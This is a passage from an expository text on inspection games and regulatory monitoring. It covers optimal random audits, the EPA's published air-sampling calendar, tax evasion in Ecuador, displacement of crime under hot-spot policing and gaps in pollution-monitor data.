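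*V*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For three periods and one inspection, this is 2/(1 + 3) = 1/2. For three periods and two inspections, it is 1/(1 + 3 + 3) = 1/7. Both match the step-by-step results.

An inspector with a single visit should give every period the same probability except the last, which gets twice as much, as von Stengel points out. Over six periods, that means 1/7 for each of the first five and 2/7 for the sixth. An agent that has seen no visit before the last period knows that one is coming and complies, so a visit then lowers its payoff by only 1, the gain it forgoes. A visit in the period of a violation lowers its payoff by 2, because the agent loses 1 instead of gaining 1. The last period therefore needs twice the probability to lower the agent's expected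 payoff by the same amount.

How long the inspector should hold back depends on whether the agent can wait. Ferguson and Melolidakis solve a variant in which a firm must dispose of a truckload of toxic waste every day. In one of their examples, legal disposal costs the firm 1/2, while dumping the load in the river costs it 1 if the inspector is watching and nothing if she isn't. The game continues even after she catches the firm. With 20 days and one inspection, she should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game with the same numbers, that probability is 1/21. The firm has to dispose of each day's load that day, so only the chance of an inspection that day affects its choice, whereas Dresher's agent has one violation to commit and can save it for later.

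### What each kind of knowledge is worth

Dresher's agent knows the odds and the part of the draw that has already happened. It doesn't know the dates still to come. With less information or more, its average gain would change as follows:

| Periods and inspections | Knows only the odds | Also sees each visit | Knows the dates in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 periods, 1 inspection | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
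| 3 periods, 1 inspection | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 periods, 2 inspections | 0 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 6 periods, 1 inspection | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 6 periods, 3 inspections | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 6 periods, 5 inspections | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |

If the agent knows only the probability of inspection in each period, the inspector can choose *m* of the *n* periods at random, with each equally likely. The agent's expected payoff from a violation in any period is then 1 − 2*m*/*n*. The agent complies if this is zero or less, so inspecting half the periods is enough to deter violations when the penalty equals the gain.

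An agent that can see inspections can exploit the periods after the last one. This advantage is greatest at middling coverage. With three inspections in six periods, an agent that can see them gains 0.24, while an agent that can't gains nothing. An inspector who visits a site can hardly hide the visit, but someone who reads one log entry in ten can easily keep secret which entries she has read. That secrecy alone puts her in the more favourable column, where the agent can't see inspections.

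Knowing the dates in advance helps the agent far more. The agent then gains the full 1 unless the inspector covers every period, so partial coverage is no better than no inspections. Going from one inspection to five in six periods cuts the agent's gain from 0.71 to 0.02, but only if the dates stay secret.

### Violations the inspector never saw

Von Stengel proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best odds of inspecting today don't depend on whether the agent has already done what it set out to do. An inspector can therefore set those odds without knowing what happened in the periods that weren't inspected.

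In his extension of Dresher's game, the agent can commit several violations, at most one per period, and the game ends when the inspector catches one. The violations can differ in value. For example, the most valuable in a series of thefts of nuclear material may be the one that completes a bomb. The probability with which the inspector should inspect depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. With three periods and one inspection, she should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4 whether the agent intends one violation or two. But if each violation is worth 1, the agent violates in the first period with probability 1/4 when it intends one and 5/12 when it intends two, and its average gain rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

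The reason is simple if the agent plans only one violation. Once it has committed that violation undetected, the inspector can no longer affect the outcome, so she loses nothing by acting as if the violation were still to come. Von Stengel looked for a similar intuition for the general case but found none, and considers the algebra the best explanation so far.

The result requires a penalty proportional to what the agent would have gained from the attempted violation, and von Stengel proves that no other kind of penalty works. If each theft were worth more than the last but the fine stayed the same, for example, the inspector would want to know which theft comes next, but the gaps in her coverage would prevent her from knowing.

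### Announcing the odds

The benefit of committing to the odds of inspection doesn't show up in Dresher's payoffs, because they count a caught violation as a win for the inspector. In practice, she would usually prefer that no violation had happened.

Suppose the inspector loses 1 if she misses a violation and still loses 1/2 if she catches one, while the agent's payoffs stay as they were. There are two periods and one inspection. Without commitment, the agent violates on the first day with probability 2/3, which makes the inspector indifferent between inspecting that day and waiting. She loses 2/3 on average.

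Now suppose she commits to inspecting on the first day with probability 0.35, slightly above the 1/3 that makes the agent indifferent. The agent expects 0.30 from violating on the first day and 0.35 from waiting, so it waits. On the second day it violates only if she has already used her inspection. This happens 35% of the time, so she loses 0.35 on average. Her loss is nearly half what it was with the same single inspection, although the agent gains slightly more than before (0.35 against 0.33).

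With Dresher's original payoffs, committing to odds of 1/3 would leave the inspector's average loss at 1/3, the same as without commitment. Commitment helps only by deterring violations, so it benefits the inspector only if she cares about preventing violations as well as catching them.

Michael Maschler first analysed commitment of this kind in the 1960s. The inspector is the natural one to make the announcement, since a country that has signed a treaty can't openly declare that it will violate the treaty with probability 2/3. To make the announcement believable, von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the other side can verify. The device also removes the inspector's temptation to skip inspections, because she no longer makes that decision herself.

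### Warning the agent

An overseer can also tell the agent something about a particular occasion. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a hospital whose computer flags suspicious look-ups of patient records, such as an employee opening the file of a neighbour or of somebody with the same surname. The hospital can warn the employee that the access may be investigated, and the employee then chooses whether to proceed or quit. At the end of the day, auditors check some of the flagged look-ups.

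Channel A from the earlier example shows why this might help an overseer whose budget is too small. An unrecorded violation there is worth 8 to the agent, the penalty is 8, and the threshold is 0.50. Suppose the overseer can audit only 40% of occasions. Without warnings, a violation earns the agent 1.6 on average, so it always violates.

Suppose that the overseer shows a warning on 80% of occasions, chosen at random, and conducts all its audits on those occasions. An agent that sees the warning faces an audit with probability 0.4/0.8 = 0.50, just enough to deter it from violating. On the remaining 20% of occasions, it sees no warning, violates, and faces no audit. Its average gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, the same as before, but it commits a fifth as many violations. If each unrecorded violation causes 10 units of damage and the overseer can undo the recorded ones, the average damage falls from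 6 to 2 with no extra audits.

The overseer can't improve on this by warning the agent every time, because the chance of an audit after a warning would then fall to 40% and the agent would ignore the warning. To keep its warnings credible, the overseer has to give no warning on some occasions.

An attacker could beat the scheme by quitting at every warning and trying again until none appears. Yan and colleagues have the hospital reserve 1% or 5% of its audit budget for people who come back after quitting. An attacker might also wait until late in the day, when the auditors have committed most of their budget, which is the problem of the last period in Dresher's game. To prevent this, their program spends as if more alerts were still to come.

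Warnings also deter honest users. In three months of logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 18.6% of users who received a warning gave up, and the great majority of alerts are false alarms. Yan and colleagues prove that the best warning policy never leaves the auditor worse off than auditing alone, since the auditor can always choose to warn nobody. Warning nobody is the best policy once the expected loss from honest users who give up exceeds the loss from a missed violation.

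They tested their method on 10.75 million look-ups from 56 working days, with about 460 alerts a day and enough budget to audit between 30 and 70 of them. Warnings improved the auditor's expected result by 3% to 77%, with the greatest improvement when the budget was large and the auditor lost little for each honest user who quit. The look-ups were real, but the researchers used a hypothetical attacker, which they assumed to be acting alone and perfectly rational, and set its gains and losses with advice from an expert.

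### A calendar that anyone could read

For years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posted the coming year's air sampling dates on its website. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets limits on airborne particles, and an area that exceeds them faces stricter permits for its factories and may lose federal highway funding. Many monitors draw air through a filter that a technician has to collect and a laboratory has to weigh. To save money, the EPA allowed many sites to sample only one day in six, all on the same days.

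The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year if it sampled one day in six and $41,000 if it sampled every day. Daily sampling cost about twice as much and yielded six times as many samples. Roughly 600 sites were on the six-day schedule, which saved about $12 million a year in a network that cost $48 million.

It is usually hard to tell whether anyone exploits such a calendar, because nobody measures what happens on the other days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, solved this problem with a NASA satellite that passes over the United States every morning and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block in each 10-by-10-kilometre square. Zou compared sampled and unsampled days from 2001 to 2013 in the areas surrounding 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule, in 563 counties.

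Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on sampled days than on the other five days of each six-day cycle, which hardly differed from one another. The gap is about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The working week can't explain it, because samples taken every sixth day fall on each day of the week equally often.

Zou ran several placebo tests, looking for the same gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one:

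- Around sites that sampled every day, pollution was no lower on the dates in the six-day calendar.
- More than 800 sites that measure hazardous pollutants mostly follow the same calendar, but no air quality standard depends on their readings. They showed no gap either.
- At 490 sites that the authorities closed during the period, the gap was about 2.1% while the site operated and disappeared afterwards, although the calendar continued.

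After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on what would have been its sampling days and stayed about the same on other days. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on sampled days without polluting more on other days to make up for it.

The gap averaged 1.6% but varied widely. It was over 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual legal limit at the time, and there was no detectable gap when the level had been far below the limit. Pollution two or more months earlier made no difference, nor did pollution in later months. If particles at ground level follow the satellite measure, a 1.6% gap means that a county's true average is about 1.3% above its sampled average. A 7% gap means it is nearly 6% above, which would matter most in counties close to exceeding the limit.

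Zou doubts that factories could have coordinated this themselves, since they don't usually see last month's readings. Local governments do see them, and they bear some of the consequences of exceeding the limit. Many issue public warnings on days when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and use less energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings from between 2004 and 2013 and found that governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a sampling day. That is only about 100 extra warnings, too few to explain the whole gap, but it is direct evidence that some officials took the calendar into account. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers. These plants typically run at about 60% of capacity and can easily move production from one day to another, unlike a coal power plant that runs around the clock.

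Sites that sampled one day in three had a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Zou concludes that sampling twice as often may greatly reduce the problem, though he did find a response around one-in-three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

### Scheduled gaps and outages

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, repeated the comparison with newer data in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (September 2025). It used daily estimates of fine-particle pollution from 2014 to 2020, which combine satellite images, weather data and readings from ground monitors. Pollution was about 9% higher on days when one-in-three-day sites were off, and about 4% higher when daily sites were off. The result for one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive.

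This is almost the reverse of the pattern Zou found, and Zou's study is more convincing. The watchdog's national analysis compared days when monitors were on with days when they were off, without adjusting for season, weather or location, and it didn't exclude wildfires. Since the estimates draw partly on ground monitors, they might also differ on days when the local monitor is running, even if emissions are the same. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses with the watchdog.

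A site-by-site check found that, of 423 sites that sampled intermittently, 151 had significantly worse air when they were off and 17 had significantly better air. Among 609 daily sites, the counts were nearly equal, with 22 having worse air when they were off and 24 having better. At 31 of the 173 sites with worse air when off, adjusting for the gap would move the reading from meeting the 2024 limit to exceeding it.

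The EPA Office of Inspector General states that its results don't indicate malicious behaviour at any particular site. That caution is especially necessary for daily sites, which have no scheduled days off. A one-in-three-day site is off on dates that the EPA fixed a year earlier, without knowing what the air would be like, so if pollution is consistently higher on those dates, somebody has probably responded to the calendar. A daily site misses days because an instrument fails, a technician services it or the power goes out, and some of these events are themselves linked to pollution. A wildfire, for example, can fill the air with smoke and cut off a monitor's electricity on the same day.

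The outage may also be deliberate. State and local agencies run the monitors and generally need valid readings for only 75% of scheduled samples, so an agency that expects high pollution on a given day could schedule maintenance for that day. The watchdog found no case of this. A deliberate outage can look the same as an accidental one in the data, whereas the fixed calendar allowed Zou to rule out most innocent explanations.

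The watchdog recommended that the EPA share the calendar only with the agencies and laboratories that need it. The EPA agreed, and since December 2024 it has released the dates only on a "need to know" basis. This may help less than it seems, because anyone who knows one sampling date can work out the rest by counting, as long as the cycle stays strictly regular. And the agencies that still receive the calendar belong to the local governments that Zou found timing their public warnings to it.

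A random calendar would solve the first problem but not the second. Technicians have to know when to change the filters, and Zou points out that dates drawn at random at the start of the year might still reach local polluters. The EPA would have to give the dates to a party that has a reason to misuse them.

Recording every day avoids the problem, and it has become cheaper. In January 2025, automatic monitors that need no laboratory cost an average of about $22,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for filter-based ones. The share of fine-particle sites on an intermittent schedule fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023. The EPA also agreed that by the end of January 2026 it would build a tool that compares monitor readings with independent measurements and flags suspicious sites.

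Even continuous recording can help a polluter that sees the readings as they come in. In 2017, the Texas environmental regulator sent a company data from a nearby monitor every five minutes. According to a news report that the watchdog cites, the company allegedly used the data to adjust its emissions so that the monitor detected less. Oklahoma's regulator gave one of the company's plants comparable access, then withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

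### Testing a secret draw

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates an overseer that can keep its audit dates secret. A firm reports a figure between 0 and 1 to a regulator in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. In the main test of secrecy, an auditor picks four rounds at random and compares the reported figure with the true one in each. The firm wants to overstate its figure by 0.05.

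If the firm knows which rounds the auditor will check, it reports honestly in those and overstates in the other eight. The auditor detects this in none of 30 runs. Auditing every round after the first suspicious result does no better, because the firm is honest in the rounds that would trigger the extra audits. That policy is a reasonable response to carelessness, but it doesn't catch an agent that knows the audit dates.

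Burnat and Davidson then keep the same odds but hide the drawn audit dates from the firm. They try two strategies for the firm, which either overstates in every round or guesses which rounds the auditor will check and is honest in those. The auditor catches both strategies in all 30 runs.

This result follows from simple counting. A firm that always overstates is bound to do so in an audited round. A firm that guesses which four rounds will be audited, and overstates in the rest, escapes only if all four guesses are right, a 1 in 495 chance. Both firms overstate in most rounds. A firm that overstated only once in the 12 rounds would escape two times in three. With Dresher's payoffs of 1 and −1, it would gain 1/3 on average, so the secret draw would not deter it. A heavier penalty might, but the simulation includes no gains or penalties and doesn't look for the firm's best strategy. Its data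 are also synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the overstatement partly to make the effects visible. The simulation therefore shows how much a leaked draw helps one kind of cheat, but not how real firms would behave if the draw were secret.

A firm can also escape in a round that the auditor does check, by giving her less evidence. The auditor allows for chance variation, so she objects only if the reported figure *r* differs from the true one by more than

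1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *n* is now the number of cases behind the report. For a figure near 0.5, this tolerance is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. An overstatement of 0.05 stands out in the larger sample and passes as noise in the smaller one. A firm that can choose how many cases to include can therefore overstate in every round, and auditing all 12 would not expose it.

Keeping the audit dates secret doesn't help here, because the firm doesn't need to know them. The auditor can instead refuse any report based on fewer than 500 cases, which would keep the tolerance below 0.05. In the simulation, this rule catches the shrinking sample at the first audit. It would also flag an honest firm that had only 400 cases.

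## Moving misconduct to channels that are not recorded

*Displacement* is an agent's move from a recorded channel to a less recorded one. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the firm that shrinks its sample replaces a kind of cheating that the auditor can detect with one that she can't.

An overseer can easily mistake displacement for deterrence, because recorded violations fall in both cases. The agent with three channels gains 8 from an unrecorded violation in A, 4 in B and 2 in C, and loses 8 from a recorded one in any channel. At first the overseer records only A, on 20% of occasions. The agent still does best by violating there, gaining 4.8 on average, and the overseer records about 20 violations over 100 occasions. The overseer then raises coverage to just above 50% in A and 33% in B, and the recorded violations stop. If it also covers C on just over 20% of occasions, the agent has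 become honest. If it leaves C uncovered, the agent violates there on all 100 occasions. No violations are recorded in either case, but in the second, total harm has fallen only if violations in C do less damage than those in A.

### A channel that the overseer cannot record

Now suppose the overseer cannot record C. The agent can always get 2 there, however much the overseer monitors A and B. Reducing what the agent can get from A and B to 2 each takes coverage of 0.375 and 0.167, or 0.54 in total. The overseer could raise the total to 0.83, where A and B are worth nothing to the agent, but the extra 0.29 would have no effect because the agent would already be using C.

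A heavier penalty doesn't lower this floor either. With a penalty of 72 instead of 8, the overseer needs a total coverage of only 0.10 to bring what the agent gets from A and B down to 2, but the agent still gets 2 from C, where nobody catches it.

Extra coverage can do harm by moving the agent, as in Deutsch and colleagues' seven-site game. Suppose again that an unrecorded violation does 10 units of damage and a recorded one does none. With coverage of 0.37 in A and 0.17 in B, the agent slightly prefers A, and the damage averages 6.3. If the overseer raises coverage in A to 0.38, the agent moves to C and the damage is 10. An overseer who can't close C may therefore want to keep A slightly more attractive than C, so that the agent stays where a violation might be recorded.

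Otherwise, the overseer has to close C or make violations there less valuable. For example, halving the value of a violation in C would lower the floor to 1.

Using C may also cost the agent something, such as the time to learn a new method or the risk of involving an accomplice. If it pays this cost on every occasion, the floor falls by the same amount:

| Agent's cost of using C | Agent's payoff floor | Useful coverage of A, B | Total |
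| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0.38, 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.41, 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.44, 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.83 |

The overseer still has to provide the coverage that brings A and B down to the lower floor. Once using C reduces the agent's payoff by 2, covering A and B is enough to make the agent honest, even though nobody ever records C.

Many of the burdens of switching channels arise only once. Suppose learning to use C takes effort equivalent to 10 units of payoff, and each violation there gains the agent 2. The agent breaks even after five violations, so it will switch if it expects fifty more opportunities but not if it expects three. A trial that lasts a few weeks may therefore show no displacement where a permanent policy would cause it.

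### When the unrecorded channel is useful work

Employees also have to divide their effort among duties, and their employer can't measure all of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this choice, using the dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores as an example. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. (In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.)

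Let *m* be a teacher's effort on skills that the test measures and *u* her effort on everything else. The school observes only a score, equal to *m* plus random noise, and pays her a salary plus a bonus of α per point. How tiring she finds the work depends only on her total effort, *m* + *u*. An extra hour is therefore equally tiring either way, but only an hour on *m* raises her expected bonus. If α is positive, she puts all her effort into *m*.

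Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work without incentive pay. If α is zero, the teacher does that amount and doesn't mind how she divides it, so she divides it as the school wishes. A bonus might make her work longer, but the school would lose all of *u*. If *u* is essential to a useful education, the best bonus is zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate and the teacher doesn't mind risk.

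The result is less extreme when the two kinds of effort are only partial substitutes. Suppose that each extra unit of *m* the bonus brings about takes away *k* units of *u*. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

α = (value of another unit of *m*) − *k* × (value of another unit of *u*).

If those values are 10 and 6 and *k* is 0.5, the school should pay a bonus of 7, not 10. If another unit of *u* is worth 20 instead of 6, the school should pay no bonus. If work on one skill makes the other easier to teach, *k* is negative and the bonus should be above 10. If the teacher dislikes risk, a noisy test is another reason for a smaller bonus, because the school has to compensate her for an uncertain income.

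Penalties have the same effect as bonuses. An employer who punishes slow work but can't measure careless work will get faster, more careless work.

The case for weak incentives depends on the agent's goodwill. The teacher covers the unmeasured skills if the school leaves her alone, and a strong bonus would draw her away from them. But the agent in the three-channel example does nothing useful in C, and reducing the coverage of A would only move its misconduct back to A.

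Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider remedies that don't involve pay. An employer can restrict competing activities, for instance by banning personal business during working hours. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one employee under strong incentives and the rest to another under weak ones, so that the first has no unmeasured tasks to neglect.

Fast-food chains seem to follow this logic. At the time, franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of their sales and kept the rest, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value, so has a reason to look after it, whereas a company manager might neglect it if given a large sales bonus.

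### Revenue and costs on Ecuadorian tax returns

A company pays tax on its profit, so it can evade tax by understating its revenue or overstating its costs. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began to check revenue on a large scale. The authority compared each firm's declared revenue with reports from its customers, credit card companies, customs and banks. In 2011 and 2012, it emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared too little revenue, asking them to correct their returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010.

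The sales were long past, so firms could change only what they reported. The researchers compared each firm's corrected return with its original. Firms that received no notice almost never revised their old returns, so the notices very probably prompted the changes.

Only 19% of the notified firms amended their returns for 2008, 11% for 2009 and 16% for 2010. Some emails never arrived, and the authority couldn't prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice unless it had delivered the notice by hand, which was expensive.

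Among the firms that raised their declared revenue, the increase depended on whether they knew the authority's estimate of their revenue. The notices for 2009 and 2010 included this estimate, and firms added 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy. More than a third of the firms that amended those returns matched the estimate exactly. The notices for 2008 included no figure, and firms added only 36 cents per dollar.

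Firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added, so their taxable profit rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of discrepancy. They most often changed "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could verify only with a full audit. The notices brought in about $2 million. If the firms that amended had corrected only their revenue, they would have owed about $23 million more.

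Carrillo and colleagues doubt that firms added both revenue and costs mainly because they had forgotten to declare part of their business, though forgetting would have the same effect. Their reasons are that 28% of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and that the profit margin on what firms added was unrelated to the margin they had first declared.

Some of the added costs may have been real. In the researchers' model, the authority is most likely to audit firms whose profits are low relative to their revenue, so a firm that wants to avoid an audit hides some of its real costs along with its revenue. Once it has to admit the revenue, it can declare those costs too. The authority can't tell real costs from false ones without an audit, so the researchers couldn't determine how many of the 96 cents were false. Either way, checking revenue alone recovered very little tax. Carrillo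 and colleagues suggest letting firms deduct only costs that are easy to verify, which would close the channel the firms moved to.

### Fake receipts

In a later campaign, the authority could also check some of the costs. Ghost firms are fake companies that issue false receipts so that real companies can claim deductions. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023), in *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, estimate that nearly 5% of Ecuadorian firms that could have used such receipts did so in 2015. Firms must name their suppliers to claim a deduction, so once the authority had identified 811 ghost firms in 2016, it could look up their clients. It sent 2,382 notices to 1,589 companies, stating the amount of false costs and asking them to correct their returns for 2010 to 2015.

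About a quarter of the notices led the firm to reduce its declared costs within 90 days. These firms cut their declared non-labour costs by 98 cents for every dollar the authority had challenged. Some also declared higher costs elsewhere, mainly for labour, inventory and finance, so total declared costs fell by 72 cents. The firms therefore offset 26 cents of each dollar, compared with 96 cents in the earlier campaign. They didn't systematically reduce their declared revenue, perhaps because they feared the authority would check it against their customers' records. Their tax bills rose by $20.6 million, or 81%.

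We would expect this from the floor in the three-channel example, since firms had fewer unchecked lines to move to. But the two campaigns also differed in other ways. The median notice about ghost firms challenged $181,000 of costs, while the median revenue discrepancy in the earlier campaign was between $42,000 and $66,000. Using false receipts is also a more serious offence than understating revenue, so firms may have been keener to settle.

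The authority also chose to pursue the ghost firms' clients, which are mostly established companies and can't easily disappear. A ghost firm can vanish and reappear under another name, sometimes with a stolen identity, so shutting one down may achieve little. About 13% of the clients went out of business between 2015 and 2017, whether or not they had received a notice. Carrillo and colleagues warn that if the authority repeats the campaign, fraudsters may replace their ghost firms more often to stay ahead of the list.

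Firms in Ecuador were already avoiding a known recording threshold. Payments above $5,000 must go through the financial system, which leaves a trace. Claimed purchases from ghost firms cluster just below that amount and are rare above it, while the same companies' purchases from real suppliers don't cluster there. Displacement can therefore leave a pattern an overseer can search for. The authority didn't know about this pattern when it compiled its list.

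### Police patrols and the streets nearby

Crime is a harder test of the theory, because offenders can apparently move to a nearby street. *Hot-spot policing* concentrates officers on the small places where much of a city's crime occurs. If offenders always moved elsewhere, the policing would not reduce the city's total crime.

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of hot spots policing, and 62 of the tests reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The effect on nearby areas could be calculated for 40 tests, of which 29 favoured an improvement nearby and 11 favoured displacement. On average, nearby areas improved slightly.

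The only statistically significant displacement overall was around foot patrols in Philadelphia. Violent street crime fell by 23% where the officers walked, and this reduction was larger than the increase nearby.

Criminologists call an improvement in neighbouring areas a *diffusion of crime control benefits*. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, a review, credits Ron Clarke and David Weisburd with coining the term in 1994 and reports that displacement is rarely total. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies, reports that displacement appears to be uncommon in larger areas too.

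A trial in Bogotá is an important exception. Researchers randomly assigned 1,919 street segments to extra policing and city services or to a comparison group. Property crime moved to nearby streets, where it rose by more than it fell on the patrolled streets. Braga and colleagues question this trial because many of the streets it compared were next to each other and its crime categories mixed violent and property offences.

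Most of the tests looked for displacement only within a block or two, or a few hundred feet. If patrols pushed 20 crimes from one street into a district that normally has 1,000, the district's total would rise by only 2%, which researchers could easily miss. They could also miss an offender who switches to a type of crime that victims seldom report. These problems make the absence of displacement less certain, but they don't explain why the nearest streets improved.

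### What decides whether misconduct moves

The three-channel example helps explain why firms in Ecuador shifted so much and street offenders apparently so little. Suppose that the overseer has covered A and B enough to deter violations there. Let *b* be the probability of recording that the agent believes C to have, and *s* the cost of switching to C. The agent expects to gain

2 × (1 − *b*) − 8*b* − *s* = 2 − 10*b* − *s*

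from moving there, and it moves if this is positive.

The 2 in this formula is the agent's gain from the substitute channel, which depends on how closely that channel matches what the agent wants. On a tax return the match is perfect, since a dollar of extra cost cancels a dollar of extra revenue. Streets are less interchangeable. Braga and colleagues point out that a dark corner with an abandoned building beside a busy road gives a drug seller hiding places and a steady flow of customers. The next street may have neither. In Jersey City, policing cut drug crime at one site by 58% and prostitution at another by 45%. Researchers interviewed arrested offenders there and found that the offenders hadn't moved to the surrounding areas.

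There is some evidence that crimes committed for money move more readily than fights. In Newark, robbery moved to nearby blocks while aggravated assault fell in those blocks. In Camden, vehicle crime moved and violent crime didn't. But the pattern is weak at best, because burglary in Camden also fell nearby and the crime that moved in Philadelphia was violent.

Because *b* is only a belief, an agent that loses nothing by switching will stay honest if it thinks the overseer records C on at least 20% of occasions, even if C has no recorder. If switching lowers its payoff by 1, a belief of 10% is enough. Crime may fall on streets near a patrol because offenders notice more police but don't know where the patrols end.

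Any deterrent effect of partial monitoring should fade as people learn what is monitored. In a drunk-driving trial in India by Banerjee and colleagues, checkpoints that rotated among three places cut night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while checkpoints that stayed in one place had no significant effect. According to EGAP's research guide *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, the researchers' explanation is that drivers learn where the checkpoints are.

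American coal-fired power plants can tell from the wind when an air quality monitor will pick up little of their smoke, because this happens when the wind blows from the monitor towards the plant. Sun (2025), in *Go with the Wind*, compared wind directions from 2011 to 2022 with the plants' daily emissions, which are measured by instruments inside the plants. When the wind shifted by one standard deviation towards carrying smoke away from the monitor, a plant's sulphur dioxide emissions rose by 0.8%, or 172 pounds. The plants burned no more fuel, so Sun suspects that they partly switched off their pollution controls, which is cheap to do and saves money.

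The plants' own instruments recorded the extra pollution, but whether a county meets the legal limits depends on the air monitors. The response was larger, at 1.2%, when the nearest monitor was in the plant's own state. Sun found no significant response when the nearest monitor was in another state, whose regulators had no direct authority over the plant.

Sun estimates that the response is about half as large as the one Zou found to the EPA's published sampling calendar, and suggests that plants respond less when coverage is harder to predict. The comparison is rough because Zou's figure is for particles over a whole area and Sun's is for gases from individual plants.

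## When the agent can switch the recorder off

The coal plants that adjusted to the wind could avoid the air monitors but not control them. An agent that controls the recorder can act as it likes and remove the record instead.

In channel A of the three-channel example, coverage of just over 50% normally deters the agent from violating. But if the agent can switch the recorder off before it acts, and nobody penalises the gap, every violation gains it the full 8. Raising coverage to 100% doesn't help the overseer, because the agent can still switch the recorder off. A heavier penalty for violations doesn't help either, just as it didn't in the channel that the overseer couldn't record. If the overseer accepts a gap on one occasion in ten, the agent can violate on ten occasions in a hundred and gain 80.

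The switch is useful only to an agent that knows, in time to use it, which occasions it wants to hide.

### An allowance for missing data

Most overseers have to accept some missing data. The EPA requires state and local agencies to collect at least 75% of their air samples each quarter, and ignores the days they miss. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) point out in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that this amounts to assuming the air on those days was the same as on the others.

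Take a quarter of 90 days, with pollution at level 10 on 68 days and at level 30 on the other 22. The limit is 12. The true mean is

(68 × 10 + 22 × 30) / 90 = 14.9,

so the area is over the limit. The agency may miss a quarter of the days, which allows it 22. If the missing days have nothing to do with pollution, the reported mean will be within about 1 of the true one 19 times out of 20. If the agency chooses them, it can skip every bad day and report 10.

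| Days without data | Days recorded | Reported mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 14.9 |
| 22 at random | 68 | about 14.9 |
| 9 bad days | 81 | 13.2 |
| 15 bad days | 75 | 11.9 |
| All 22 bad days | 68 | 10.0 |

The agency can pass by skipping 15 bad days, which is fewer than the EPA allows. If the EPA allowed only 10% of days to be missing, the agency could skip only nine and would still be over the limit, whichever days it chose.

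The agency also has to predict which days will be bad. If it uses all 22 shutdowns, at least 16 of them must fall on bad days to bring the reported mean below 12. In many states this is realistic, because the agency that runs the monitors also produces the air quality forecasts.

A monitoring agency that misses more than 25% of its samples faces little penalty for that alone, because the EPA labels the area "unclassifiable" but in practice treats it like one that meets the limits. Recording very little doesn't rule out a violation, since 11 days of fine-particle readings in a calendar quarter can be enough for the EPA to find one. The agency benefits more from skipping the days when pollution is high.

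The daily limit for fine particles is easier to manipulate than the annual one. It applies to the 98th percentile of a year's readings, averaged over three years. In a fully sampled year, the 98th percentile is roughly the eighth-worst day. If an agency skipped the eight worst days every year, the limit would apply to roughly the sixteenth-worst.

### The sensor on the firehouse roof

On 9 September 2013, two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge were closed for five days as political retribution, causing huge traffic jams. A fine-particle sensor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, so an ordinary breakdown explains it at least as well as a cover-up does.

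Mu and colleagues asked whether the sensor tended to stop when local officials expected bad air, rather than trying to settle what happened that week. Pollution alerts show what the officials expected, because agencies base them on forecasts and often issue them a day ahead.

Jersey City had 21 alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. The researchers compared the week around each alert with days 11 to 30 days away from it. The sensor normally produced data on 88% of days. That rate was 10 percentage points lower in alert weeks and almost 29 points lower on the alert day and the day before, a relative drop of 33%.

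With only 21 episodes, chance might explain the drop. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison 5,000 times, each time with 21 random dates, none within a month of a real alert. Only 1.4% of the random sets produced a difference as large as the real one, in either direction.

### Searching more than 1,300 sensors

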